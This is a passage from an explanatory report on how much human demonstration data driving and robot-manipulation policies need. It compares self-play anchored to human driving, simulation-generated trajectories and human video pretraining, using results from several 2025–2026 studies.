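Human driving still shaped the student's training, although the student did not learn where to steer from human trajectories. The scenes came from 335,000 recordings of 20 seconds each, or about 1,860 hours. Pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements, and the real images came from instrumented cars.

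The teacher can also base its decisions on things the student can't see. CARLA's hand-written expert drivers, a common source of demonstrations in that simulator, have the same problem. They read the position and speed of every road user and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, then apply rules for steering and braking. A camera-based policy then learns to copy them.

Suppose the car often passes a parked van, and one time in ten a cyclist is about to come out from behind it. The program brakes only when the cyclist is there. The learner's images are the same either way, so cloning teaches it to brake with probability 0.1. The learner should slow down every time, but the program never demonstrates that because it has access to the cyclist's position. This is the imitation gap described earlier, and it is worse with such a program than with a human demonstrator, who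 can't see through a van either. Engineers can limit the program to what the cameras could show, or let the learner practise with rewards.

### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues asked how much human data is needed to keep self-play close to human conventions. In the first of their method's two stages, they clone a policy, called the anchor, from a small sample of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They use only the path of the car that made each recording, which an expert human drove. The main result uses 200 nine-second scenes, or 30 minutes of driving.

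In the second stage, they freeze the anchor and train a new policy from scratch by self-play. The reward is 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training minimises

L = L_PPO + λ · KL(anchor ‖ policy)

L_PPO is the loss of proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that GIGAFLOW also uses. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the situations that the new policy reaches. Suppose that at some junction the anchor waits with probability 0.9 and the new policy with probability 0.1. The divergence is

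0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

With λ = 0.075, this adds about 0.13 to the loss. If both wait with probability 0.9, it adds nothing. The term nudges the policy towards human habits, but a large enough difference in reward can outweigh it.

Training covers 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The table gives results on 10,000 new scenes in which every other road user repeats a recorded human trajectory. A collision counts as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the policy's car and the car was moving towards it. The imitation model, SMART, also had a round of training on its own simulated driving.

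| Method | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off road | Reached destination without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation | 52 days (full dataset) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
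| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play cut the at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for imitation on the full dataset. Increasing the human data from 30 minutes to 30 hours did not clearly change the collision rate. The anchor policy reached its destination without incident in only 37% of scenes, so most of the new policy's skill came from self-play.

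Without the anchor, agents rushed to their destinations in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds with it. The anchor also reduced their average distance ahead of or behind the human driver's position from 13.3 metres to 5.6, and made collisions less violent. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

### Replayed people and borrowed starting points

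Adding 30 minutes of human data barely changed the overall success rate in the table. The policy reached its destination without incident in 96.8% of scenes, compared with 96.7% for self-play alone. At-fault collisions fell by 1.4 percentage points, but departures from the road rose by 0.8 and collisions that didn't count as at fault rose by 0.7. The anchored policy drives more slowly, so recorded cars that can't brake may hit it from behind more often. Anchoring seems to have replaced dangerous failures with milder ones, which is valuable but a smaller improvement than a threefold drop in collisions.

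Replayed people don't react, so the replay test can't fully measure coordination. A real driver might brake to let the car in, hesitate, or take advantage of its caution. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents directly against the replayed cars, and these agents had at-fault rates of 0.2% to 0.3% in the replay test but 0.8% to 1.2% when every car ran the same policy. An agent can therefore do very well in the replay test by learning to avoid cars that never respond.

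The researchers picked out the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed the most other paths. In these scenes, the at-fault rate with 30 minutes of human data rose to 2.6%, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone and 2.7% for imitation on the full dataset. The anchor still helped a lot, but its advantage over imitation had almost disappeared. When the intelligent driver model controlled the other cars, so that they reacted, the at-fault rate on these scenes was 2.8% for the anchored policy and 3.8% for plain self-play. This is some evidence that the anchor also helps outside replays.

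The 30-minute figure also leaves out a second use of human data. Each training scene takes its road layout, starting positions and destinations from a log, and a car's destination is where its human driver was when the recording ended. With the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate was 14% when self-play used 10 scenes and 0.7% when it used 50,000. At nine seconds a scene, 50,000 scenes amount to 125 hours of logs. Cornelisse and colleagues argue that this scene information is much cheaper to collect than demonstrations. GIGAFLOW's random starting points suggest that a program could generate it, but nobody in these studies tested the 30-minute anchor with generated scenes.

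### SPACeR and simulated traffic

In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained self-play agents to behave like a much stronger model of human driving. This reference model was trained on Waymo's recordings and received the whole scene as input, while each agent received only its own surroundings. Training rewarded the agents for actions to which the reference model gave high probability, and penalized them for diverging from its probabilities.

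Chang and colleagues use KL(policy ‖ reference) as the penalty, while Cornelisse and colleagues use KL(reference ‖ policy). The order affects which human behaviors the agent may ignore. If people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a policy that always goes left incurs a penalty of only ln 2, or about 0.7, under Chang and colleagues' version, so the agent can commit to one human habit. Under Cornelisse and colleagues' version, the penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of going right approaches zero, which pushes the agent to keep all the human habits.

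Realism was scored by comparing simulated traffic with recorded traffic in measures such as speed and distance to other vehicles.

On this scale SPACeR reached 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. Most of the improvement over self-play came from the penalty, and the reward for likely actions added little. Agents trained with a much smaller reference model, which itself scored only 0.64, still reached about 0.73. This fits Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that a weak anchor is enough.

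Like the open-loop tests described earlier, the realism score penalises good alternatives to what the human driver did. Chang and colleagues give the example of a car that turned into a parking lot in the log. Their agent drove straight on, legally and safely, and received a lower score.

SPACeR's main purpose is to simulate traffic for testing other driving software. Its network is about 50 times smaller than the imitation model's and simulates roughly ten times as many scenes per second. Because the simulated drivers have to behave like real ones, developers need human data even if the car under test never copies a person. Chang and colleagues tested 38 planners in SPACeR's traffic and found that the planners' scores agreed less with replay tests than their scores in the imitation model's traffic did. They take this as a sign that their agents react more realistically. The lower agreement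 does suggest that the agents react, but unrealistic reactions would also lower it.

*TerraZero* (2026), which trains driving policies by self-play without demonstrations, argues that an imitation loss ties a policy to logged behaviour and stops it exploring freely. This is a minor problem in ordinary traffic, where the anchored policies far outperformed their anchors, but a more serious one in emergencies. Half an hour of normal driving probably contains no emergencies, so the anchor's probabilities in them are close to guesswork, and the penalty still pulls the policy towards those probabilities. A developer could weaken the penalty in situations unlike the anchor's training data, though none of these studies tried it.

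### What developers report

These experiments don't show which mixture of data developers use to train the cars now on public roads. Waymo's two imitation studies started from human logs and added artificial failures or rewards, but they date from 2018 and 2022. Rowe and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that cloning human logs was still the dominant way to train models that drive directly from sensor data. They expect the most capable real-world policies to combine human data with self-play.

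PlusAI (2026), a developer of driverless trucks, promotes self-play as a source of safety-critical moments that are rare in real driving. It also says that cooperative behaviour, such as yielding to a merging vehicle, "emerges on its own". Yielding did emerge on its own in Tartu, but the wrong car yielded more often than the right one.

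## Robot manipulation: demonstrations by people and demonstrations made in simulation

A robot arm doesn't have to move like a person, but developers record people because people already know how to fold a shirt or insert a plug, and nobody has managed to write most of that knowledge as a program. But every hour of recorded data takes up a person's time. A simulator can produce trajectories continuously, though a policy that learns from them may not be able to handle real objects.

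### Three ways to record people at work

Teleoperation records the robot's own camera images and commands, which are the data a robot learner needs. It also occupies a robot and an operator, and the movements tend to be slow. Generalist, a robotics company, attributes the slowness to the lack of force feedback, the delay between the operator's movement and the robot's, and poor views of the work. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1.0 to 1.7 hours, excluding setup, to collect 50 successful humanoid-robot demonstrations of tasks such as carrying a hat to a cabinet. ABC, a public dataset that *DreamFAR* (2026) uses to compare simulators, holds about 3,500 hours of robot recordings across 201 tasks.

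A hand-held gripper is a copy of the robot's fingers that a person carries and squeezes. It can record demonstrations without a robot, and its movements transfer to a robot more easily than those of a bare hand, but each hour of data still takes an hour of a person's work.

First-person video is the cheapest of the three to collect, since people can wear a camera while doing a job they would do anyway. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *EgoDex* that existing collections such as Ego4D don't record hand positions or focus on handling objects. They used Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks every finger joint in three dimensions, to record 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, from tying shoelaces to folding laundry. Even perfect tracking doesn't capture how hard the fingers pressed, and a hand can do things that a two-fingered gripper can't.

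GR00T 2, a robot model that NVIDIA announced in November 2026, learned from all three kinds of data. Its figures in the table come from *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

| Collection | Kind of recording | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | Teleoperation | 3,500 |
| GR00T 2 | Teleoperation | 23,500 |
| GR00T 2 | Hand-held grippers | 10,000 |
| EgoDex | First-person video with hand tracking | 829 |
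| GR00T 2 | First-person video | 403,000 |
| GEN-1, by Generalist | Wearable devices | More than 500,000 |

### The 100,000-year data gap

Half a million hours is still small next to what language models learn from. In the editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. (At 250 words a minute without sleep, a person would read about 130 million words a year, so 100,000 years corresponds to some 13 trillion words.) Robots need video paired with motor commands, and the largest such dataset at the time contained about one year of data. Many people and robots had collected it in just under a year, and at that rate robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

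The estimate depends heavily on the collection rate, which has already changed. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reports more than 10,000 new hours of data a week, or about 59 years of data every year. At that rate, filling the gap would take 1,700 years. If the rate doubled annually, it would take about 11 years. However, these recordings come mostly from people with wearable devices, so they aren't quite the data Goldberg was counting.

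It's also unclear whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Goldberg assumes a general-purpose robot does, but a robot that packs phones evidently needs far less.

Goldberg doubts that other sources can supply the missing data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering precise finger movements from flat images is an unsolved problem, and he calls simulation "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. He proposes building robots with conventional engineering, putting them to work and saving what they record. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. People step in when a machine drops a package, but the machines do nearly all of the moving. So Goldberg, though a prominent sceptic of simulation, doesn't argue that the missing data must be human demonstrations.

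### Pretraining on human activity

Most large robot models now go through pretraining, in which a network learns from a broad collection of recordings before anyone adapts it to a task. For its first such model, GEN-0, Generalist used 270,000 hours. The company found that the error in predicting the next action on a new task falls with the number of pretraining trajectories, D, according to a power law:

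L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21%, and cutting the remaining error by another 21% would take ten times as much data again. The law held only for large enough networks. A model with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while models with six or seven billion kept improving with more data.

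Generalist also found that training on one supplier's "do-anything" data, which resembles the play described earlier, gave prediction errors at most about 1% lower than training on the same supplier's recordings of specific tasks. The difference is tiny, but it at least suggests that a company loses little by letting the people who make its recordings choose what to do.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026 and was pretrained without robot data. For each new task, Generalist adds about one hour of robot data, from which the model has to learn both the task and how to move the robot's body.

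| Task | Without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The jump from 19% to 64% is the clearest evidence that recordings of human activity help, because it compares a pretrained GEN-0 with an untrained copy. The step to 99% also involved reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the extra recordings. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and can work faster than its demonstrators. Generalist says the model did not reach 99% on some of the tasks it tried.

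Results with first-person video are similar. *EgoScale* (2026) pretrained a policy on more than 20,000 hours of such video. Each time the data doubled, the policy's error in predicting people's hand movements fell by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. Lower error was associated with better performance on real robots. The policy still needed a small amount of further training on matched recordings of people and robots. NVIDIA reports that, for its GR00T N1.7 model, going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video more than doubled average task completion.

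GR00T 2 is a world-action model, a single network that predicts both what the cameras will show next and what the robot should do. A video of a person inserting a part contains no robot commands, but the network can still learn from it what happens when the part meets the slot. In a controlled comparison, adding more human video raised average progress on 72 real tasks from 50% to 70%.

易 also describes tests on 50 tasks that the target robot had never done. GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts without demonstrations and in 95% after five demonstrations per task, which took less than three minutes to record. In another test, a robot learned to lay and wet a filter paper in a funnel purely from demonstrations by people, though it still needed general movement data from its own body. It succeeded 65% of the time. Google DeepMind (2026) similarly says that its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 model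 adapts to an entirely new robot with a few hours of data.

The number of demonstrations needed for a new task has therefore fallen from the 100 or 200 common in earlier studies to as few as five. The human effort has moved into pretraining, where one dataset serves every task. None of these comparisons tested pretraining on human data against pretraining on an equally large body of simulated experience, so they show that human data helps a great deal but not whether it is necessary.

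### How a program multiplies demonstrations

The cheapest way to get more from a demonstration is to copy it into new situations. MimicGen, the program described earlier that turned 10 demonstrations into 1,000, does this by moving the gripper's path along with the object. Haldar, Johannsmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Point Bridge*, give the rule:

new gripper pose = T_new · T_old⁻¹ · old gripper pose

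A pose is a position and an orientation. T_old is the object's pose in the demonstration, and T_new is its pose in the new scene. Multiplying the gripper's pose by T_old⁻¹ expresses it relative to the object, and multiplying by T_new converts the result back to room coordinates.

Suppose a mug stands 40 centimetres to the right of the robot's base and 10 centimetres in front of it, and the operator's gripper approaches from a point 5 centimetres nearer the robot. In the new scene, the mug stands 60 centimetres to the right and 30 centimetres in front, turned a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The rule turns the 5-centimetre offset by the same amount, so the gripper approaches from the right, starting 65 centimetres to the right of the base and 30 centimetres in front. The program applies the rule to every step of a segment before it joins the segments.

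The program has to know where every object is before the gripper touches it, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a real kitchen. Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) add in *HyperSim* that joining segments this way can produce jerky movements. If the gripper grasps the mug by its handle in all ten demonstrations, it will also do so in all thousand copies.

### MolmoBot, trained without demonstrations by people

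MolmoBot, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the strongest test so far of whether simulation can replace people altogether. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes how its developers generated 1.7 million trajectories with no operator and no physical robot:

1. A program picks one of more than 200,000 ready-made indoor scenes and adds objects for the robot to handle.
2. It randomises the lighting, surface textures, friction, weights, camera positions and the robot's starting pose.
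3. A scripted planner, which has the exact position of everything, chooses a grasp from a precomputed library, checks that the arm can reach it and carries out the movement.
4. The program adds noise to the planner's actions, so that the arm drifts off course and the recording shows how to get back. If a grasp fails, the planner tries again.
5. A policy learns to imitate the planner from camera images and a written instruction. Training gives triple weight to the retries.

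The fourth step deals with the compounding errors described earlier. A person's demonstrations contain recoveries only when the person makes a mistake, while a program can generate as many mistakes as the developers want.

The developers then ran the policy on a real arm, with objects and rooms it had never encountered. They compared it with π0.5, a Physical Intelligence policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data and then fine-tuned on human demonstrations for the same type of robot. Each policy attempted 120 pick-and-place trials in four settings.

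| Policy | Source of robot data | Success |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated planner | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated planner | 46.5% |
| π0.5 | Mostly human demonstrations | 39.2% |

MolmoBot-Pi0 uses the same simulated data as MolmoBot but copies the network design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Changing the network while keeping the data fixed accounts for 33 of the 40 points by which MolmoBot beat π0.5. The remaining seven points are MolmoBot-Pi0's lead over π0.5, which could easily be due to chance with 120 trials. That lead probably understates the value of the data, though, because π0.5 has design improvements that MolmoBot-Pi0 lacks. π0 is the fairer comparison because it shares MolmoBot-Pi0's network design, and MolmoBot-Pi0 clearly outperformed it.

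The comparison also calls for caution because MolmoBot trained on only a handful of tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them down, while the Physical Intelligence models learned a much wider range. A specialist may beat a generalist at its speciality wherever its data came from. Even so, a policy that had never learned from a person moving a robot succeeded in nearly four out of five real attempts, which refutes the claim that pick-and-place requires human demonstrations.

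MolmoBot did much worse with doors. A version trained only to open them succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulation, but on a real robot it grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two. Hardware faults interrupted some of these trials, and nine is a very small sample. But pulling a door also requires a firm grip and coordinated movement of the whole robot, so small errors in the simulation matter more.

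The developers also varied the data to see which aspects mattered. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 trajectories steadily improved real-world picking. Adding more types of object soon stopped helping on the real robot, and adding more rooms made little difference, which is surprising for a method built on variety. The developers suggest that the range of shapes and contacts matters more than the range of backgrounds, perhaps because the vision-language model inside the policy had already learned from ordinary images to handle unfamiliar surroundings.

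### Zero-HLM and the value of cheap repetition

Yang and colleagues' Zero-HLM combines human and synthetic demonstrations. People demonstrate each task a few times, and a program generates the rest. The robot is a humanoid that has to walk as well as use its hands. In one task it carries a banana from a table to a basket. In another it squats to pick up a hat and puts it on a cabinet. In the third it carries a fruit basket with both arms, pushes a cabinet door shut with its foot and sets the basket on a stool.

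An operator teleoperates a simulated robot through 15 successful demonstrations of each task, 45 in all. A program cuts them into segments of walking, handling and leg work. For each new arrangement of the room, it plans a new walking route and shifts the hand movements by the same rule as MimicGen. A separate controller then tries to carry out the whole motion without the robot falling, and the program keeps only the successful attempts.

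A humanoid rarely stops exactly where the plan intended, and an arm that reaches from the wrong spot misses the banana. Zero-HLM corrects for this by moving the table. If the robot stops 10 centimetres too far left, the program shifts the table by the same amount and runs the motion again. This would not be acceptable in a test, but it is valid for training because the recording shows a correct way to act in the new arrangement. Without this correction, the share of usable attempts on the banana task fell from 61% to 16%. The full program produced 4,800 successful trajectories.

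The table gives results on the real robot, with 20 attempts per task. Every policy started from the same pretrained model, GR00T N1.7.

| Training data per task | Banana | Hat | Basket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 8/20 | 11/20 | 9/20 | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated | 7/20 | 10/20 | 9/20 | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 12/20 | 15/20 | 13/20 | 66.7% |
| 100 real and 400 simulated | 9/20 | 11/20 | 8/20 | 46.7% |
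| 100 real and 800 simulated | 11/20 | 12/20 | 9/20 | 53.3% |

Yang and colleagues report a 20-point advantage for simulated data over real data, but they compared 800 simulated trajectories with 100 real ones. With 100 of each, the two did about equally well, so the advantage came from having eight times as many simulated trajectories. The researchers did not collect 800 real demonstrations for comparison.

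The comparison is still fair in practice, because simulators are useful for producing data in quantity. The program is only 1.8 times as fast as a person, but it can run overnight. At the rates in the study, generating 800 trajectories for each of the three tasks would take about 38 hours on a machine with eight graphics cards, while collecting 100 real demonstrations of each would take an operator about eight hours.

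The range of positions covered by the data made a bigger difference. The researchers moved the robot's starting point, the objects and the targets to places that the real demonstrations didn't include. The policy trained on real data succeeded in 23% of 100 attempts, while a policy whose simulated data covered those places succeeded in 69%. An operator could also have recorded demonstrations there, but each new place would have taken more hours of work.

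Results with less data are far more modest. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, used about 800 planner-made trajectories for each of four simple tasks, such as lifting a banana and opening a drawer. Their policy succeeded in 35% of 40 real attempts. Policies trained on 10 and 50 real demonstrations per task succeeded in 5% and 25%, but these used a different, smaller kind of network, and the difference between 25% and 35% is only four successes in 40, which could easily be due to chance. The method resembles MolmoBot's but used about one five-hundredth as many trajectories. This plausibly explains why it succeeded less often than MolmoBot, which improved steadily with more data, although the models and tasks also differ.

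### Mixing real and simulated data

Many developers avoid the choice by co-training a policy on both. The loss is a weighted sum,

L = w · L_real + (1 − w) · L_sim

where w sets how much the real examples count. Dong and colleagues tried this on a robot that picks parts out of a deep bin and sorts them. Simulated data alone gave a success rate of 75%, and adding a few dozen human demonstrations raised it to 95%. With 20 trials per policy, that means 19 successes instead of 15, so some of the improvement may be luck.

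In Zero-HLM, by contrast, adding 800 simulated trajectories to 100 real demonstrations gave a success rate of 53.3%, lower than the 66.7% from the simulated trajectories alone. A smaller experiment suggests that the problem was the simulated images rather than the movements. The researchers recorded 25 real demonstrations with the banana on the lower part of the table and made 25 simulated ones with it on the upper part. A policy trained on both picked it up from the upper part in only two of five attempts, compared with four of five for a policy trained on the simulated data alone. When they replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with real ones, the policy succeeded in all ten attempts, five in each area.

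Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, offer a general explanation. They show that a well-trained diffusion policy in effect averages over its two datasets, and that the real one gets the weight

w · p_real / (w · p_real + (1 − w) · p_sim)

Here p_real and p_sim measure how closely the current situation resembles the examples in each dataset, as the network represents them internally. With 50 real demonstrations and 3,000 simulated trajectories, all counted equally, w is 0.016. If the network represents real and simulated images the same way, p_real and p_sim are equal and the real data gets a weight of 1.6%. The robot then acts as if it were in the simulator, even where real friction calls for a different movement. If p_real is 100 times p_sim, the real data's weight rises to about 62%. If the network's representations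 of real and simulated images have nothing in common, that weight is close to 100% and the simulated data contributes almost nothing.

Co-training works best between these extremes, when the network links a real mug and a simulated mug to similar actions but can still distinguish real images from simulated ones. In a toy experiment, this balance explained about half of the variation in error, while the mixing weight w explained about a fifth. On robot tasks, a method that encouraged both properties raised success by about another 20%. The banana experiment fits this account if the network represented simulated and real images too differently to apply what it had learned in simulation about the upper part of the table to real images.

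One way to combine real and simulated demonstrations is to replace the images with points. Haldar and colleagues represent every scene, real or simulated, as a few points in space on the relevant objects and the gripper, so a real mug and a simulated one give the policy nearly the same input. They report improvements of up to 44% over earlier methods with simulated data alone, and up to 66% with a small amount of real data added.

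Another approach is to select the simulated data more carefully. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of successful runs on the real robot and uses influence functions, described earlier, to estimate which simulated trajectories make those runs more likely. It keeps trajectories that score well and that support different runs than the trajectories already chosen do. On three real tasks, co-training on this selection beat co-training on the full simulated set by 65, 35 and 80 percentage points. In the CuraEval experiments described earlier, by contrast, no selection of human demonstrations clearly beat using them all. Discarding data seems to help much more when some of it leads to behavior that only works in a simulator.

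In *DreamFAR*, an operator demonstrates tasks in a simulator, without a robot. The simulator is a world model that the operator steers with a pair of control arms. Training on 75 real demonstrations and 75 recorded in the world model gave 63% average progress at putting bags of chips in a basket, nearly double the result with the real ones alone. The mixture had twice as many demonstrations, and the test had only ten trials, so the result doesn't establish how much a demonstration recorded in the world model helps. The method reduces the need for robots more than the need for human work, since an operator still performs every demonstration and the world model was trained on teleoperation data.

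### Scenes and demonstrations built by AI

Until recently, the main expense of simulation was paying an engineer to build the scene. Zero-HLM has an AI agent do most of that work. Someone photographs the room with a phone, and a program reconstructs its appearance. The agent then builds a matching set of solid objects in 3D software, gives them weights, friction and hinges, and checks that the cabinet opens and that dropped objects fall properly. Building the scene and seven objects took a little over seven hours and cost about $23.

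*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single video. The system identifies the objects, generates a 3D model of each and estimates its physical properties. It then creates variations, called cousins, such as a mug with a different handle, a new layout, or another task that the same objects allow. Training on varied objects, layouts and tasks improved average success on real robots by 17%, 21% and 40% respectively. The first few variations probably help much more than the last few thousand, which would explain why more rooms barely helped in MolmoBot. That comparison already had a large collection of scenes, while SimFoundry begins with one.

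Agents are much worse at producing the demonstrations themselves. Yang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the 15 source demonstrations for each task and full information about the simulator, and had it generate new trajectories. It needed more than five hours for every 50 successes on the banana and hat tasks, compared with about 35 minutes for Zero-HLM's program, and it produced no successes on the basket task. A policy trained on 100 of its trajectories per task also did poorly on the real robot, succeeding in 4 of 20 attempts with the banana and 0 of 20 with the hat. With the same number of trajectories from Zero-HLM, the policy succeeded in 7 and 10 attempts, even though both sets had passed the same checks in simulation. A trajectory can therefore reach the goal and still be a poor example to copy. Zero-HLM's trajectories may work better partly because they stay close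 to the movements of a person's hands.

A general-purpose model can also control the robot directly, with no separate policy to train. According to 易, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the two-arm tasks in RoboDojo, and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the RoboLab-120 benchmark. But GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds for each decision, while a fast version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth of a second. This difference matters when objects slip, swing or fall.

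### What people still contribute

Descriptions such as "zero real data" usually mean that no real robot trajectories were used for the task in question. People still contribute to all these systems in other ways.

| System | Demonstrations of the task | Other human contributions |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | None | Planners, scenes and success checks, and a model pretrained on images and text |
| Wang and colleagues' policy | None | Planning software and a pretrained video model |
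| Zero-HLM | 15 per task, in simulation | Photographs, success checks and a robot model pretrained partly on human video |
| GEN-1 | About an hour of robot data | Half a million hours of recorded human activity |
| GR00T 2 | None to five | 403,000 hours of video and 33,500 hours of other demonstrations |

Someone has to define the success checks. They must decide when a banana counts as being in a basket, and whether knocking over a cup on the way makes the attempt a failure. In simulation, these rules act as a reward because they determine which trajectories enter the dataset. Writing them takes much less work than demonstrating the task, but it requires the same kind of judgement.

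Pretrained vision is a larger dependence on human work. MolmoBot handled types of object missing from its robot data about as well as familiar ones, and its developers think the vision-language model may be responsible. That model learned from pictures and text that people made, although none of it shows how to move a gripper. If "human data" includes such material, all of these systems depend on it. But the argument for human data in control is about recorded human behaviour, which MolmoBot did not need.

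Zero-HLM is a less clear case than its title suggests. In addition to using the 45 demonstrations, it starts from GR00T N1.7, whose pretraining included human video. The study doesn't include a policy without that pretraining, so the simulated trajectories may work well partly because the network had already learned from the video how hands approach objects.

### Cloth, liquids, force and fingers

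Simulation has succeeded mainly with solid objects. Goldberg's explanation is that when a gripper closes on something, the outcome depends on exactly which surfaces touch, how much they give and how friction changes from one spot to the next. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

*MolmoB0T* therefore restricts itself to rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, and lists soft objects and tasks that involve sustained contact as open difficulties. For laundry, the best evidence still comes from policies that began with human data. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, and π∗0.6 improved its folding through practice only after extensive demonstrations. None of the simulation-only policies here were tested on folding cloth or pouring a liquid, so it is unknown how badly they would do.

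Force is hard to capture accurately in either human or simulated demonstrations. Ordinary video doesn't record it and teleoperators often can't feel it, while a simulator calculates it from a model of contact that may be wrong. ForceWAM, as described earlier, learned from pressing and sliding on a real robot, and a script that replaced the human demonstrators would have to run on a real robot too.

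Human video has its most obvious advantage in tasks that need skilled use of the fingers. EgoScale transferred what it learned to several designs of robot hand, and NVIDIA reports contact-rich tasks with hands that have 22 joints. MolmoBot used simple two-fingered grippers. Zero-HLM's humanoid had proper hands, but a single command opened or closed each one. Writing a planner for 22 joints is much harder than writing one for a gripper, whereas people coordinate their fingers without thinking.

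The range of tasks that robots can learn in simulation is growing, though. In *Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA's announcement of its November releases, Docca (2026) describes researchers using simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. These tasks involve tight fits and, with cables, objects that bend. *MolmoB0T* proposes that simulation supply most of the data and that people record only what nobody can script or simulate well.
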